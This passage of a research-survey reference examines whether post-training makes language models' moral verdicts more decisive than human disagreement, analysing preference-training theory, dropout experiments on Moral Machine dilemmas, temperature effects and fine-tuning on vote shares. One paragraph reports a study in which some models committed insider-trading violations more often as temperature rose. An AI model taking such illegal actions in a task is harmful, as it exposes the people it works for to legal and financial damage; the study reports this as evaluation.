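Setting a equal to b gives ordinary preference training. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, a model that starts at 0.70 ends at 0.72, the same result as with the temperature of 10. But the method rescales the probabilities of whole replies, whereas ordinary temperature changes each token separately and soon produces nonsense in longer text.

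They tested the method on versions of Mistral 7B. At similar quality, it gave more varied replies than raising the temperature, though quality eventually fell. The best settings lay between ordinary training and a = 1. On two sets of factual multiple-choice questions, ordinary preference training worsened calibration, while enough extra weight on entropy made it better than before preference training. This supports the theory's account of confidence, but the experiment did not compare the models with splits in human moral opinion.

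Xiao and colleagues had earlier proposed a method that corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. In theory it matches the reward model's preferences exactly, but it made OPT-1.3B produce unnatural text, perhaps because the entropy term rewards spreading probability over all possible strings of tokens, nearly all of which are meaningless. They therefore applied the entropy term only where the starting model's probability was high enough, and kept the usual penalty elsewhere.

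This revised method reduced the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The remaining error is still large. Assuming natural logarithms, a model that always split its preference 50/50 would have a divergence below 1.57 on any pair of replies where the reward model's preference is less lopsided than about 99 to 1.

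The Llama model with the lower divergence also had lower entropy than the ordinary one (0.79 against 1.05), so it matched the reward model better while producing less varied text. Its replies were more than twice as long, and if they were also more uniform in length, this could explain part of the gain. As in the theory, the target was the reward model, which may misrepresent people.

### Rewards for correct answers

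When a problem has several correct answers, the rewards used to train reasoning models don't favor any of them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without a penalty, a model earns the same reward however it divides probability among the correct answers, even if it puts all of it on one.

The training process can still favour one answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the correct answer that starts out most likely eventually takes all the probability. If a moral dilemma had two acceptable verdicts and training rewarded both, a model that initially gave one of them 51% of the time could end up always giving it. A penalty should in principle preserve the starting proportions, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small one can lead to the same collapse when the model cannot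 represent the ideal distribution.

A program can rarely check the answer to a moral dilemma, so rewarding correct answers would affect moral judgement only if the habit of settling on one answer carried over from other problems. The evidence that it does is indirect. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* reports that reasoning models were worse at predicting disagreement. Reasoning improved the predictions of models trained on preferences, so the reward for correct answers is a more likely cause than reasoning itself.

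### Raters and expressed doubt

Raters may also make models sound more certain by choosing replies without hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four preference datasets and found expressions of uncertainty in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. Emphatic expressions such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters seem to have disliked hedging without liking emphasis.

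The difference is small, but under the formula, training could enlarge it. If raters preferred plain replies to hedged ones by 55 to 45, a model that was equally likely to give either before training would, with b = 0.1, give the plain reply 88 per cent of the time afterwards. An open reward model trained on these collections penalised hedging heavily. On questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain wording, 0.82 for emphatic wording and −1.86 for hedged wording.

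Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on examples used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Llama 2 models changed in the same direction between the base and chat versions. These are older models answering factual questions, where a plain answer is often better. The comparison also measured wording rather than choice, and a model can add "some would disagree" to a verdict it gives in every run.

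The closest early evidence on moral judgements comes from *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They collected 25 yes-or-no answers from people to each of 62 moral stories and 144 stories about causes, all taken from psychology papers. The table compares two OpenAI models, one trained on examples of good replies and a later one trained with RLHF. Agreement is the percentage of stories on which the model's answer and people's answers fall into the same class (yes, no or ambiguous). Separation is how well the model's probabilities distinguish stories where most people said yes from those where most said no, with 0.5 being chance.

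| Measure | Causal: examples | Causal: RLHF | Moral: examples | Moral: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 37.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 | 20.2 |
| Separation | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Average absolute error | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.74 | 2.61 |

On the causal stories, the later model was somewhat better at identifying the majority's answer, but its probabilities were further from the human shares, as we would expect if training had made its answers more extreme. On the moral stories it was worse on every measure, so extra confidence alone does not explain the change. The improvement on the causal stories is too small to rely on, because the margins of error on the agreement figures are between 5.6 and 8.1 percentage points. The models were also successive commercial releases, so they may have differed in more than the use of RLHF.

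### Base models and their trained versions

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version removes much of this doubt. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three pairs of open models, using 59 questions on economic opinion from the Pew Research Center. In one test, the models answered in their own words as survey participants, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's four options. In the other, the models directly estimated the percentage of people who chose each option. The table gives the total variation distance from people's answers, averaged over the general public and six demographic groups.

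| Model pair | Answers: base | Answers: post-trained | Estimates: base | Estimates: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training moved the models' own answers much further from people's in all three pairs, even though the researchers sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5. In two pairs it improved the models' estimates of how people divide, and in the third it made them slightly worse. The post-trained models therefore still had information about that division, but their own answers did not reflect it.

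The base models' advantage comes partly from their answers being more spread out. Giving every option an equal share would score 0.271, and the base models beat that score in only 11 of 21 comparisons. But they also partly reflected how demographic groups disagree. The differences between groups in their answers correlated with the real differences at 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 after post-training. The post-trained models also exaggerated those differences to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70 per cent.

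*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, using about 26 million responses from more than 200,000 participants in psychology experiments. The comparison used a strictly proper score based on the probability each model gave to every participant's actual response. Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families almost always did worse than their base models. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training, both small by the usual conventions. In successive generations of Qwen, the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16.

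Binz and colleagues also checked whether post-training had only made the models more decisive. If training had only raised the probability of each model's most probable response, that response would have matched people's choices as often as before. They found that it matched less often, so training must also have changed which responses were most probable. No single temperature could undo that change, so the reversible sharpening in the derivation is at most part of the explanation.

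Models can still retain information about disagreement after instruction training. Moore and colleagues found that models' entropy correlated with people's on opinion questions for both instruction-trained and base models, though the same doubt about the number of options applies.

### Other explanations

Model size is another possible explanation besides post-training, because newer models are often larger. Binz and colleagues found the drop in fit at every size they tested, and the gap widened from one generation to the next even as their base models improved. Size could still contribute. In the *MoCa* results, GPT-3 Curie had a worse cross-entropy than the smaller Babbage on both kinds of story, though neither was much better than chance at separating yes from no.

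The prompt format could also matter, since a base model continues a text and a chatbot answers an instruction. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave the two kinds of model different prompts, so their comparison changes both format and training. Binz and colleagues repeated their test with several formats and still found the drop, so format is unlikely to explain all of it.

Unlike preference training on public opinion, safety training would favour the cautious or rule-abiding verdict even where most people reject it. The models that Sauter and Schirmer tested fit safety training better, because most of them leaned towards keeping the rule on dilemmas where people slightly favoured breaking it. However, raters who follow a company's guidelines could produce the same lean. Newer models in that study were also more decisive, but all 22 models had received instruction training, so the study cannot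 separate the effect of post-training from other changes between releases.

Finally, models may look decisive because researchers don't let them answer "it depends". Grief-Albert and colleagues allowed free-text answers and still found much less variety after post-training, but they sorted every answer into one of four options. In the kidney experiments by Dickerson and colleagues, models could avoid choosing but rarely did. The lack of such an option therefore probably explains only some of the decisiveness, although neither study compared base and post-trained models with and without one.

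The next table shows which comparisons hold the starting model constant.

| Comparison | Same starting model | What differs | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | yes | preference training only | factual |
| Binz and colleagues | yes | all post-training | psychology experiments |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | yes | all post-training, and the prompt | economic opinion |
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama 2 | yes | all post-training | factual |
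| Nie and colleagues | uncertain | RLHF and possibly more | moral and causal |
| Sauter and Schirmer | no | release, size and training | moral |

None of the comparisons both isolates post-training and focuses on moral dilemmas, so the case that training makes moral answers more decisive rests on similar effects in other subjects and on a theory that predicts them. A direct test would take dilemmas that many people have voted on and give them to one model after each stage of its training. Outside researchers could run this test on open models such as Olmo, but not on the leading commercial models, whose developers do not release the base versions.

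## Experiments that lower confidence while the model runs

If training makes a model's moral answers too decisive, it might be possible to soften them while the model runs, without retraining. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Dropouts in Confidence* on 32 open models, using dilemmas about self-driving cars. Most of the models moved closer to human preferences, which the researchers attribute to reduced overconfidence. The final version appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. No independent replication appears to exist.

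### The Moral Machine and the AMCE

The human data come from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which used the Moral Machine website to collect 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the user decides which of two groups the car will spare. The dilemmas vary nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or elderly, lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers, higher or lower social status, fit or less fit, women or men, pedestrians or passengers, and staying on course or swerving.

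For each factor, the researchers computed an average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the probability of sparing a group with one attribute minus the probability of sparing a group with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. For age, the AMCE is 0.49, which *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) describes as a gap of 49 percentage points. Users had to spare one group or the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Users therefore spared the young about 74.5 per cent of the time and the elderly about 25.5 per cent. For staying on course, the AMCE is only 0.06, which means about 53 per cent for staying on course and 47 per cent for changing course.

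The same calculation on a model's choices gives nine values for the model. The difference between the model and people is the distance between the two lists of values:

distance = √(sum over the nine factors of (model's AMCE − human AMCE)²)

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) introduced the comparison of language models' moral preferences with people's. GPT-4 had stronger preferences than people for saving humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers. Lowering a model's confidence might correct this kind of exaggeration.

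The AMCE is an average over many dilemmas, so it differs from the human split on any one of them. A model that spared the young in a random 74.5 per cent of dilemmas would match the human value for age exactly, without distinguishing the dilemmas that divide people from those that don't. The human values are also averages over volunteers, who Awad and colleagues report were mostly male, college-educated and in their 20s and 30s. These averages also hide differences between countries. Of 130 countries, Japan had the weakest preference for sparing larger groups, with an AMCE of 0.374.

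### Dropout while the model answers

A language model's attention layers give each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next step. Dropout sets a random fraction of these weights to zero. Developers normally use it only during training, to stop a model relying too heavily on particular connections. Kwon and colleagues turned it on while the models answered, with about 5 or 10 per cent of the weights set to zero at any time.

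The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Vicuna families and had between half a billion and 70 billion parameters. To measure distance, the researchers had each model write answers to 10,000 dilemmas that combined the factors at random. To measure confidence, they used another 9,000 dilemmas, 1,000 for each factor, and recorded the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" after the word "Case". If p is the larger probability, the confidence score is (2p − 1)², which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for certainty.

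Without dropout, most Gemma models were very confident and most Llama models much less so. Confidence depended more on the model than on the factor. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are almost indifferent between staying on course and swerving, whereas most models were about equally confident on both.

The table gives the distances for some of the models, with lower values closer to people. The means are calculated from the published results.

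| Model | No dropout | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.686 | 0.631 | 0.522 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 1.066 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.301 | 1.189 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.379 | 1.382 | 1.428 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.663 | 1.300 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.909 | 1.897 | 1.811 |
| Mean of all 32 | 1.302 | 1.265 | 1.157 |

At a rate of 0.1, the distance fell in 24 models, rose in seven and stayed the same in one. At 0.05 it fell in 26 and rose in six, but most of the changes were tiny.

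Because each distance comes from a limited number of dilemmas, changes below about 0.07 could be due to chance, according to a rough calculation original to this reference. The calculation assumes that the 10,000 dilemmas are spread evenly over the six factors that describe the characters, and that chance affects the two runs independently. At a dropout rate of 0.1, 22 of the 24 falls are larger than 0.07, but only two of the seven rises are. At a rate of 0.05, only six of the 26 falls are larger than 0.07. Dropout at the higher rate therefore almost certainly had a real effect on most models.

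The average distance fell by 11 per cent. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) measured the same distance in 75 model configurations and found that it shrank by about 21 per cent for every tenfold increase in size. On that trend, dropout reduced the distance about as much as tripling a model's size would. Models with extended reasoning were also closer to people than other models of the same size. Neither result involved adding noise, so lowering confidence is at most one of several ways to reduce the distance. But the study doesn't report confidence, and larger models may also have been less decisive.

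As a further check, Kwon and colleagues changed the answer labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "Option A" and "Option B". They report that the gains largely remained, though for Llama-3.2-3B the improvement shrank from 0.28 to 0.11. For Qwen2.5-3B they report an improvement of 0.29 with the original labels and 0.53 with the new ones, but their main table lists the improvement with the original labels as 0.50.

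For the other check, three annotators judged 100 dilemmas without knowing which answers came from the model with dropout. The model was Qwen3-1.7B, which had improved the most. With dropout, the mean squared error between its answers and the annotators' average choice fell from 0.369 to 0.263. This supports the main result, but both scores are poor. A program that always reported 0.5 would score at most 0.25. If the model's answers were single choices and not probabilities, a fairer comparison is picking at random, which would score between 0.278 and 0.5 with three annotators. The model did better than that with dropout, but it is unclear whether it did without dropout.

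### Whether the models became less confident

The title and conclusion of the paper attribute the gain to lower confidence, but the paper's own measurements make this doubtful. Kwon and colleagues separated the models' uncertainty into two parts. If p is the probability of "Case 1" on one dilemma, then

total entropy = entropy of the average p

conditional entropy = average of the entropies of each p

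mutual information = total entropy − conditional entropy

Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the model is on a typical dilemma, and mutual information measures how much its answer changes from one dilemma to another. Three invented models show the difference (entropies are in bits).

| Probability of "Case 1" | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every dilemma | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
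| 0.9 on half of them, 0.1 on the rest | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 on every dilemma | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first two models are equally confident, since each gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on every dilemma. The third is less confident, so its conditional entropy is higher.

Dropout produced highly significant increases in total entropy and mutual information but barely changed conditional entropy, so on average the models changed in the direction of the second row, not the third. Models whose mutual information rose more tended to move closer to people, while changes in total and conditional entropy had no significant relationship with the distance.

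These averages don't rule out lower confidence in particular models, since increases in some could cancel decreases in others. The researchers also measured entropy and distance on different dilemmas, and calculated distance using written answers instead of token probabilities.

Confidence could also have fallen in a way that these entropies miss. Dropout disables a new random set of weights on each run, so for the same dilemma a model might give "Case 1" a probability of 0.9 on one run and 0.1 on the next. Over many runs it would choose each case about half the time, so its confidence measured by repeated answers would be low, even though its token probabilities strongly favoured one case on every run. If the researchers ran each dilemma only once, the mutual information would include this random variation, which would look like sensitivity to the dilemma. The paper does not describe repeated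 runs, so we can't tell how much of the increase in mutual information is noise.

### Comparison with a random chooser

A program that flipped a coin on every dilemma would have no preferences, so all nine of its AMCEs would be 0. Its distance from people would be the square root of the sum of the squared human AMCEs, or roughly 1.06. This is an estimate because Awad and colleagues state the values only for age and for staying on course, and show the other seven on a chart. The comparison with this figure is original to this reference.

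At about that distance, the coin beats 22 of the 32 models without dropout. The count stays at 22 for any distance from just above 1.062 to just below 1.170, and is between 18 and 24 for any distance from 1.0 to 1.2. The coin's true distance could be a little higher than 1.06, because Takemoto's 2024 charts show the human preference for saving four extra lives, while Kwon and colleagues may have used the average preference for saving more lives, which may differ.

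The next table divides the models by whether they started farther from people than the coin. Phi-3.5-MoE, at 1.062, counts as level with it.

| Distance without dropout | Models | Closer at 0.1 | Farther at 0.1 | Unchanged | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the coin's | 22 | 15 | 6 | 1 | −0.17 |
| Level with or below the coin's | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |

Of the models that improved, 15 had started with a worse score than the coin, and they account for 78 per cent of the total reduction. Only Phi-4-mini ended up closer to people than the coin, while the other 14 were still farther away. Qwen3-1.7B, the model in the annotator check, had one of the largest improvements in the study but still ended at 1.300.

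A model that starts out farther from people than the coin can get closer just by losing its preferences. Suppose all nine of its AMCEs are multiplied by the same factor k, between 0 and 1. The squared distance is then a parabola in k, like the squared error when a model's answers are mixed with a coin toss. The distance is lower at k = 0, which is the coin, than at k = 1, which is the original model, so any amount of shrinking brings the model closer to people. The improvement of these 15 models therefore doesn't show that they came to share any human preference.

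But dropout did more than shrink the models' preferences. Six of the 22 models moved farther away, which could not have happened if dropout had only shrunk every preference by a common factor. In an example from the paper's appendix, Qwen3-8B at first tended to save fewer people, but with dropout it preferred to save more. Shrinking alone would not have reversed its preference.

The nine models that improved after starting at or below the coin's distance are better evidence for the researchers' account. To be closer than the coin, a model's preferences must on the whole point in the same direction as people's. If those preferences are too strong, weakening them will bring the model closer to people. For instance, a model whose AMCEs were all 1.5 times the human values would be at a distance of about 0.53, and shrinking them by a third would bring it to 0. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama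 models may be like this, since they started at about 0.70 and ended at 0.52 and 0.55. Their results fit the theory that lower confidence corrects exaggerated preferences, though other changes to their preferences could have had the same effect.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that dropout can worsen agreement on particular factors, such as age and species, which are among people's strongest preferences. Weakening all of a model's preferences could have this effect if the model is about right on those factors and too decisive elsewhere. A single temperature has the same weakness, as the two dilemmas with splits of 70/30 and 95/5 illustrated.

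### Attachment to one answer

Total entropy depends only on the model's average probability of "Case 1", and it rises when that average moves closer to one half. Dropout therefore made models less biased towards one of the two labels in the dilemmas used to measure entropy, whatever else it did. This could have improved the distance without making the models less confident.

Suppose a model gives "Case 1" a probability of 0.9 on every dilemma about age. If young people are equally likely to be spared under either case, the model spares them half the time and its AMCE for age is 0. The human value is 0.49, so the model's error is 0.49. Now suppose the model is just as confident but gives the probability of 0.9 to whichever case spares the young. It spares them 90 per cent of the time, so its AMCE is 0.80 and its error falls to 0.31.

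Reducing a model's bias towards one label can also increase its error. If the same model had favoured the elderly instead, its AMCE would have become −0.80 and its error 1.29. Some models may have moved farther from people because their preferences affected their answers more once the label mattered less.

This explanation works best for models that started near the coin's distance, because the label may have been hiding their preferences. It works less well for Qwen3-4B, which started at 1.917. A model that always chose "Case 1" would be at the coin's distance, so Qwen3-4B must already have had strong preferences that conflicted with people's. Weaker preferences or a better understanding of the question would explain its improvement more easily. Takemoto's 2024 study found a possible misunderstanding of this kind in PaLM 2, which sometimes saved the smaller group and explained that fewer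 people would die.

This assumes that the order of the cases varies. In the paper's sample prompts, "Case 1" is sometimes the option to swerve and sometimes the option to stay on course. If "Case 1" had always meant staying on course, a model that always chose "Case 1" would appear to have an absolute preference for staying on course. Its distance would be about 1.42 instead of 1.06, and choosing by label would explain more of the large distances.

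Position matters much less for people. The Moral Machine website randomised which outcome appeared on the left and which on the right, and Awad and colleagues found very similar AMCEs for both sides. For models, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effect of a model's moral stance from those of position, wording and the form of the verdict. Kwon and colleagues could apply a similar analysis to their models with and without dropout.

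### Sampling temperature on moral questions

Raising the temperature is a simpler way to lower a model's confidence. If lower confidence is enough to improve agreement, a higher temperature should improve it too.

Kwon and colleagues describe temperature as crucial to a model's results on the Moral Machine, but they report only one setting for each model, between 0.6 and 0.7. The 18 Llama and Qwen models also used a top-p of 0.9, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach 90 per cent of the probability. These settings make a model choose the more likely case more often than its original probabilities imply. At a temperature of 0.6, a probability of 0.79 for one case becomes about 0.90, and in the usual implementation top-p then removes the other case, so the model chooses the first every time. Some of the overconfidence that dropout appeared to correct may have come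 from these settings, and sampling at a temperature of 1 without top-p might have corrected it just as well.

The smaller gaps at temperature 1 on the Reddit dilemmas are ambiguous in the same way as the dropout results. For example, Russo and colleagues report that the gap for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.34 to 0.25, which is only as small as the gap for a 50/50 answer.

Other studies suggest that temperature mostly adds noise around stable preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose between countries on several traits, at temperatures from 0 to 1. The rankings of the 15 countries hardly changed, correlating on average at least 0.976 with the ranking at temperature 1. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), models answered a moral questionnaire while playing various characters. As temperature rose, their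 answers quickly became less consistent across repeats, while the differences between characters changed more moderately. *EMNLP* (2025), which profiled 14 models in the role of teachers, found that temperature had only a minor effect on the models' stages of moral reasoning.

None of these three studies compares a model's answers with the split in human answers at each temperature. But if the model's underlying preferences stay the same, a higher temperature can correct a lean that is too strong, but not one in the wrong direction.

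Temperature can have larger effects when a model has to act rather than choose between two answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested models in an insider-trading scenario. Changing the temperature shifted one model's rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points, while Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature. The DeepSeek and Qwen models committed violations far more often as temperature rose. Adding randomness therefore does not necessarily make a model more cautious. If a model almost always refuses a harmful act, making its choices more random makes the act more likely.

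*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that higher temperatures spread answers to survey questions more widely but also produced more invalid ones, and used a temperature of 0.9 as a compromise. If a study drops invalid answers, as Takemoto's 2024 study did, the remaining answers may come disproportionately from the easier questions. Kwon and colleagues don't report how many answers remained valid with dropout.

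At ordinary settings, many recent models vary too little for sampling to have much effect. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five frontier models, each with and without extended reasoning, and took three answers to each of 100 moral scenarios. The verdict varied on zero to seven scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Three of the five models ran at temperature 0, where little variation is expected, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their default settings. Three answers would also usually miss an answer that a model gives, say, 5 per cent of the time.

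*Decomposing Yes-No Bias* checked whether sampling explains decisiveness in two open models, Nemotron and Qwen, by comparing how often each model gave an answer with the token probability of that answer. The frequencies and probabilities agreed closely, at fitted temperatures of 1.00 and 0.90. The paper concludes that decisiveness depends largely on how strongly the model converts a moral stance into a difference between the scores of its answers, which happens before sampling.

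### Changing the prompt

Rewording the question might also make a model's answers less uniform. Kwon and colleagues cite *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* for the finding that even minor changes to a Moral Machine scenario can alter both a model's answers and how far they are from people's. A researcher could average a model's answers over many wordings, which would lower its apparent confidence wherever the answer depends on the wording. No experiment seems to isolate whether this brings the average closer to the human split. It would help only if models are sensitive to wording on the same dilemmas that divide people.

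There also seems to be no test of whether telling a model to hedge improves its match with human disagreement on moral questions. The nearest evidence is on factual questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) instructed models to express uncertainty and measured the effect on a class of overconfident errors. These errors fell by only 5.6 per cent, and the models hedged so often that they retained just 65.2 per cent of their correct answers. On moral questions, the same instruction could lead a model to add doubt to every verdict, including those on which nearly everyone agrees. As with the other methods, researchers would need to check whether the model hedged more on the dilemmas that divide people.

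### Controls that would identify the cause

A few more experiments could test whether lower confidence explains the dropout result or whether something else does. The table gives the results to expect if the gain came only from less confident answers, and the results to expect if dropout changed something else.

| Control | If softer answers are enough | If something else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the original AMCEs towards zero | Matches the gain from dropout | Falls short of it |
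| Raise the temperature until repeated answers vary as much as they do with dropout | Matches the gain from dropout | Falls short of it |
| Run each dilemma many times with dropout and keep the most common answer | The gain mostly disappears | Much of the gain remains |
| Average the answer scores over both orders of the cases, so that position cancels out | Dropout still helps | Dropout adds little, if position was the cause |

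The repeated runs would also show how much of the rise in mutual information is noise. If a model's answer to the same dilemma changes from run to run, dropout has made its choices more random. If its answer to each dilemma stays the same across runs but its answers vary more between dilemmas than without dropout, dropout has made the model more responsive to their content.

The researchers point out that more varied choices may be undesirable in high-stakes dilemmas, even when the average choice is closer to people's. They would prefer models to learn moral uncertainty from training data that reflects cultural norms, rather than have it added at random when they answer.

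The shrinking test takes the least computation of the four because it needs no new answers from any model. Anyone with the AMCEs measured without dropout can multiply them by a series of numbers between 0 and 1, then compare the smallest resulting distance from people's AMCEs with the distance at a dropout rate of 0.1. If dropout brought a model closer to people than any amount of shrinking could, it must have changed the model's relative preferences, not just weakened them.

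## Experiments that teach or prompt models to match human splits

People's votes and explanations can give a model new information about which dilemmas divide people, whereas disabling parts of the model or raising its temperature cannot. Some researchers have trained models on the votes, and others have put people's values into the prompt.

### Training on vote shares

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model sees a question with a target answer, and training lowers the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the target. When people disagree, the target can be the majority's answer alone or the share of votes for each answer. In the brother's case, 70 per cent of people answer "acceptable". If the model gives that answer probability p, the two possible losses are

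loss on the majority label = −ln p

loss on the vote shares = −0.70 ln p − 0.30 ln(1 − p)

Each training step raises or lowers the log-odds of "acceptable" in proportion to the target minus p, where p is the model's probability of "acceptable". The target is 1 when training on the majority label and 0.70 when training on the vote shares.

| Model's probability | Loss, majority label | Push | Loss, vote shares | Push |
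|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | +0.50 | 0.693 | +0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | +0.30 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | +0.01 | 1.389 | −0.29 |

With the majority label, the push towards certainty weakens but never stops. With the vote shares, it stops at 0.70 and reverses above that.

Training on individual votes has the same target on average. Out of 100 votes, 70 push up by 1 − p and 30 push down by p, so the average push is 0.70 − p. Researchers with only one vote per dilemma can therefore still train a model towards the split, but the model has to estimate it from votes on similar dilemmas.

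Training on vote shares can do more than make a model less confident. In Kohli's experiment on sentence pairs, it made the model's uncertainty follow human disagreement more closely, while label smoothing did not. The experiments on moral data lack a control like label smoothing.

### Fine-tuning on Scruples

An early test on moral questions used Scruples, a collection that Lourie, Le Bras and Choi published in 2021. One part has 10,000 "dilemmas", pairs of unrelated actions from which crowd workers chose the less ethical one. The other has 32,000 "anecdotes" from r/AmITheAsshole, with the community's verdicts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each part. They then tested the models on held-out items, using the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" to calculate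 losses, where lower is better.

| Data and model | Cross-entropy before | After | Dirichlet loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, Zephyr 7B | 0.7316 | 0.6991 | 4.702 | 3.333 |
| Dilemmas, Mistral 7B | 0.7088 | 0.6999 | 4.508 | 3.214 |
| Dilemmas, Llama 3 8B | 0.7431 | 0.6837 | 3.452 | 3.287 |
| Anecdotes, Zephyr 7B | 0.6971 | 0.6501 | 12.941 | 8.943 |
| Anecdotes, Mistral 7B | 0.6695 | 0.6654 | 12.501 | 8.535 |
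| Anecdotes, Llama 3 8B | 0.8527 | 0.6010 | 10.893 | 8.233 |

Every score improved. But if the logarithms are natural, answering 50/50 every time would score 0.693, and Zephyr and Mistral still did slightly worse than that on the dilemmas after training. A high enough temperature would have brought their untrained versions to 0.693, so training helped these two models less than adjusting the temperature alone could have. Llama beat the 50/50 baseline by 0.009, which is a small margin even for disputed questions, since a perfect model would beat it by 0.020 if every dilemma split people 60/40.

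All three trained models beat the baseline on the anecdotes, as Mistral did even before training. Part of this gain could come from learning which verdict is more common. If 70 per cent of the verdicts were the same, a program that always gave that verdict a probability of 0.70 would score 0.611, close to Llama's 0.601. A model could not improve its score this way on the dilemmas, provided the order of the two actions is arbitrary.

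It is also unclear what the anecdote scores measure. Senthilkumar and colleagues describe labelling each anecdote "right" or "wrong" by majority vote and comparing the models with these labels. A lower cross-entropy would then mean better predictions of the majority's verdict, but would show little about the minority.

One of the dilemmas pairs posting amateur work on a piano forum with being angry at a boyfriend for his lack of trust. Four in five people thought the anger was less ethical. GPT-4 gave that answer a probability of 99.8 per cent, while the untrained Llama gave a probability of 75.4 per cent that the piano post was less ethical. Measured against the human split, GPT-4's cross-entropy is 1.25 and Llama's is 1.18, where lower is better. GPT-4 sided with the majority but scored slightly worse because cross-entropy penalises near-certainty when people disagree.

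The Dirichlet loss ranks the models differently from cross-entropy. On the dilemmas, GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a reference and did not train, was the closest to people of the untrained models by cross-entropy, at 0.669, but the farthest by Dirichlet loss. The Dirichlet loss is calculated from a model's predicted share and its level of confidence in that share. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" give only the predicted share, and the paper does not explain how the researchers obtained the confidence. Without that detail, the large falls in this loss, between 24 and 32 per cent in five of the six rows, are hard to interpret.

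The paper's text also contradicts its tables, and the losses listed above for Zephyr, Mistral and Llama come from the tables. For the trained Mistral on the dilemmas, the text gives a cross-entropy of 0.6699 and the table gives 0.6999. The table's stated improvement of 1.26 per cent fits 0.6999, but the abstract's claim that the trained Mistral performs on a par with GPT-4o fits 0.6699, which would also put Mistral ahead of the 50/50 baseline. For the anecdotes, the text repeats the figures for the dilemmas.

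Even the trained models did worse on cross-entropy than the older, much smaller BERT and RoBERTa models in the original Scruples work. So a larger model with more general knowledge didn't necessarily predict these judgements better.

### Fine-tuning on choices between kidney patients

Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on choices made by 132 people. Each person had judged 40 pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. The researchers used each person's first 30 choices for training, 3,960 examples in total, and the last 10 for testing. They trained one version on forced choices and another on choices that included flipping a coin. The table shows the percentage of people's decisions that the models predicted correctly.

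| Model | Forced choice: before | After | With coin: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

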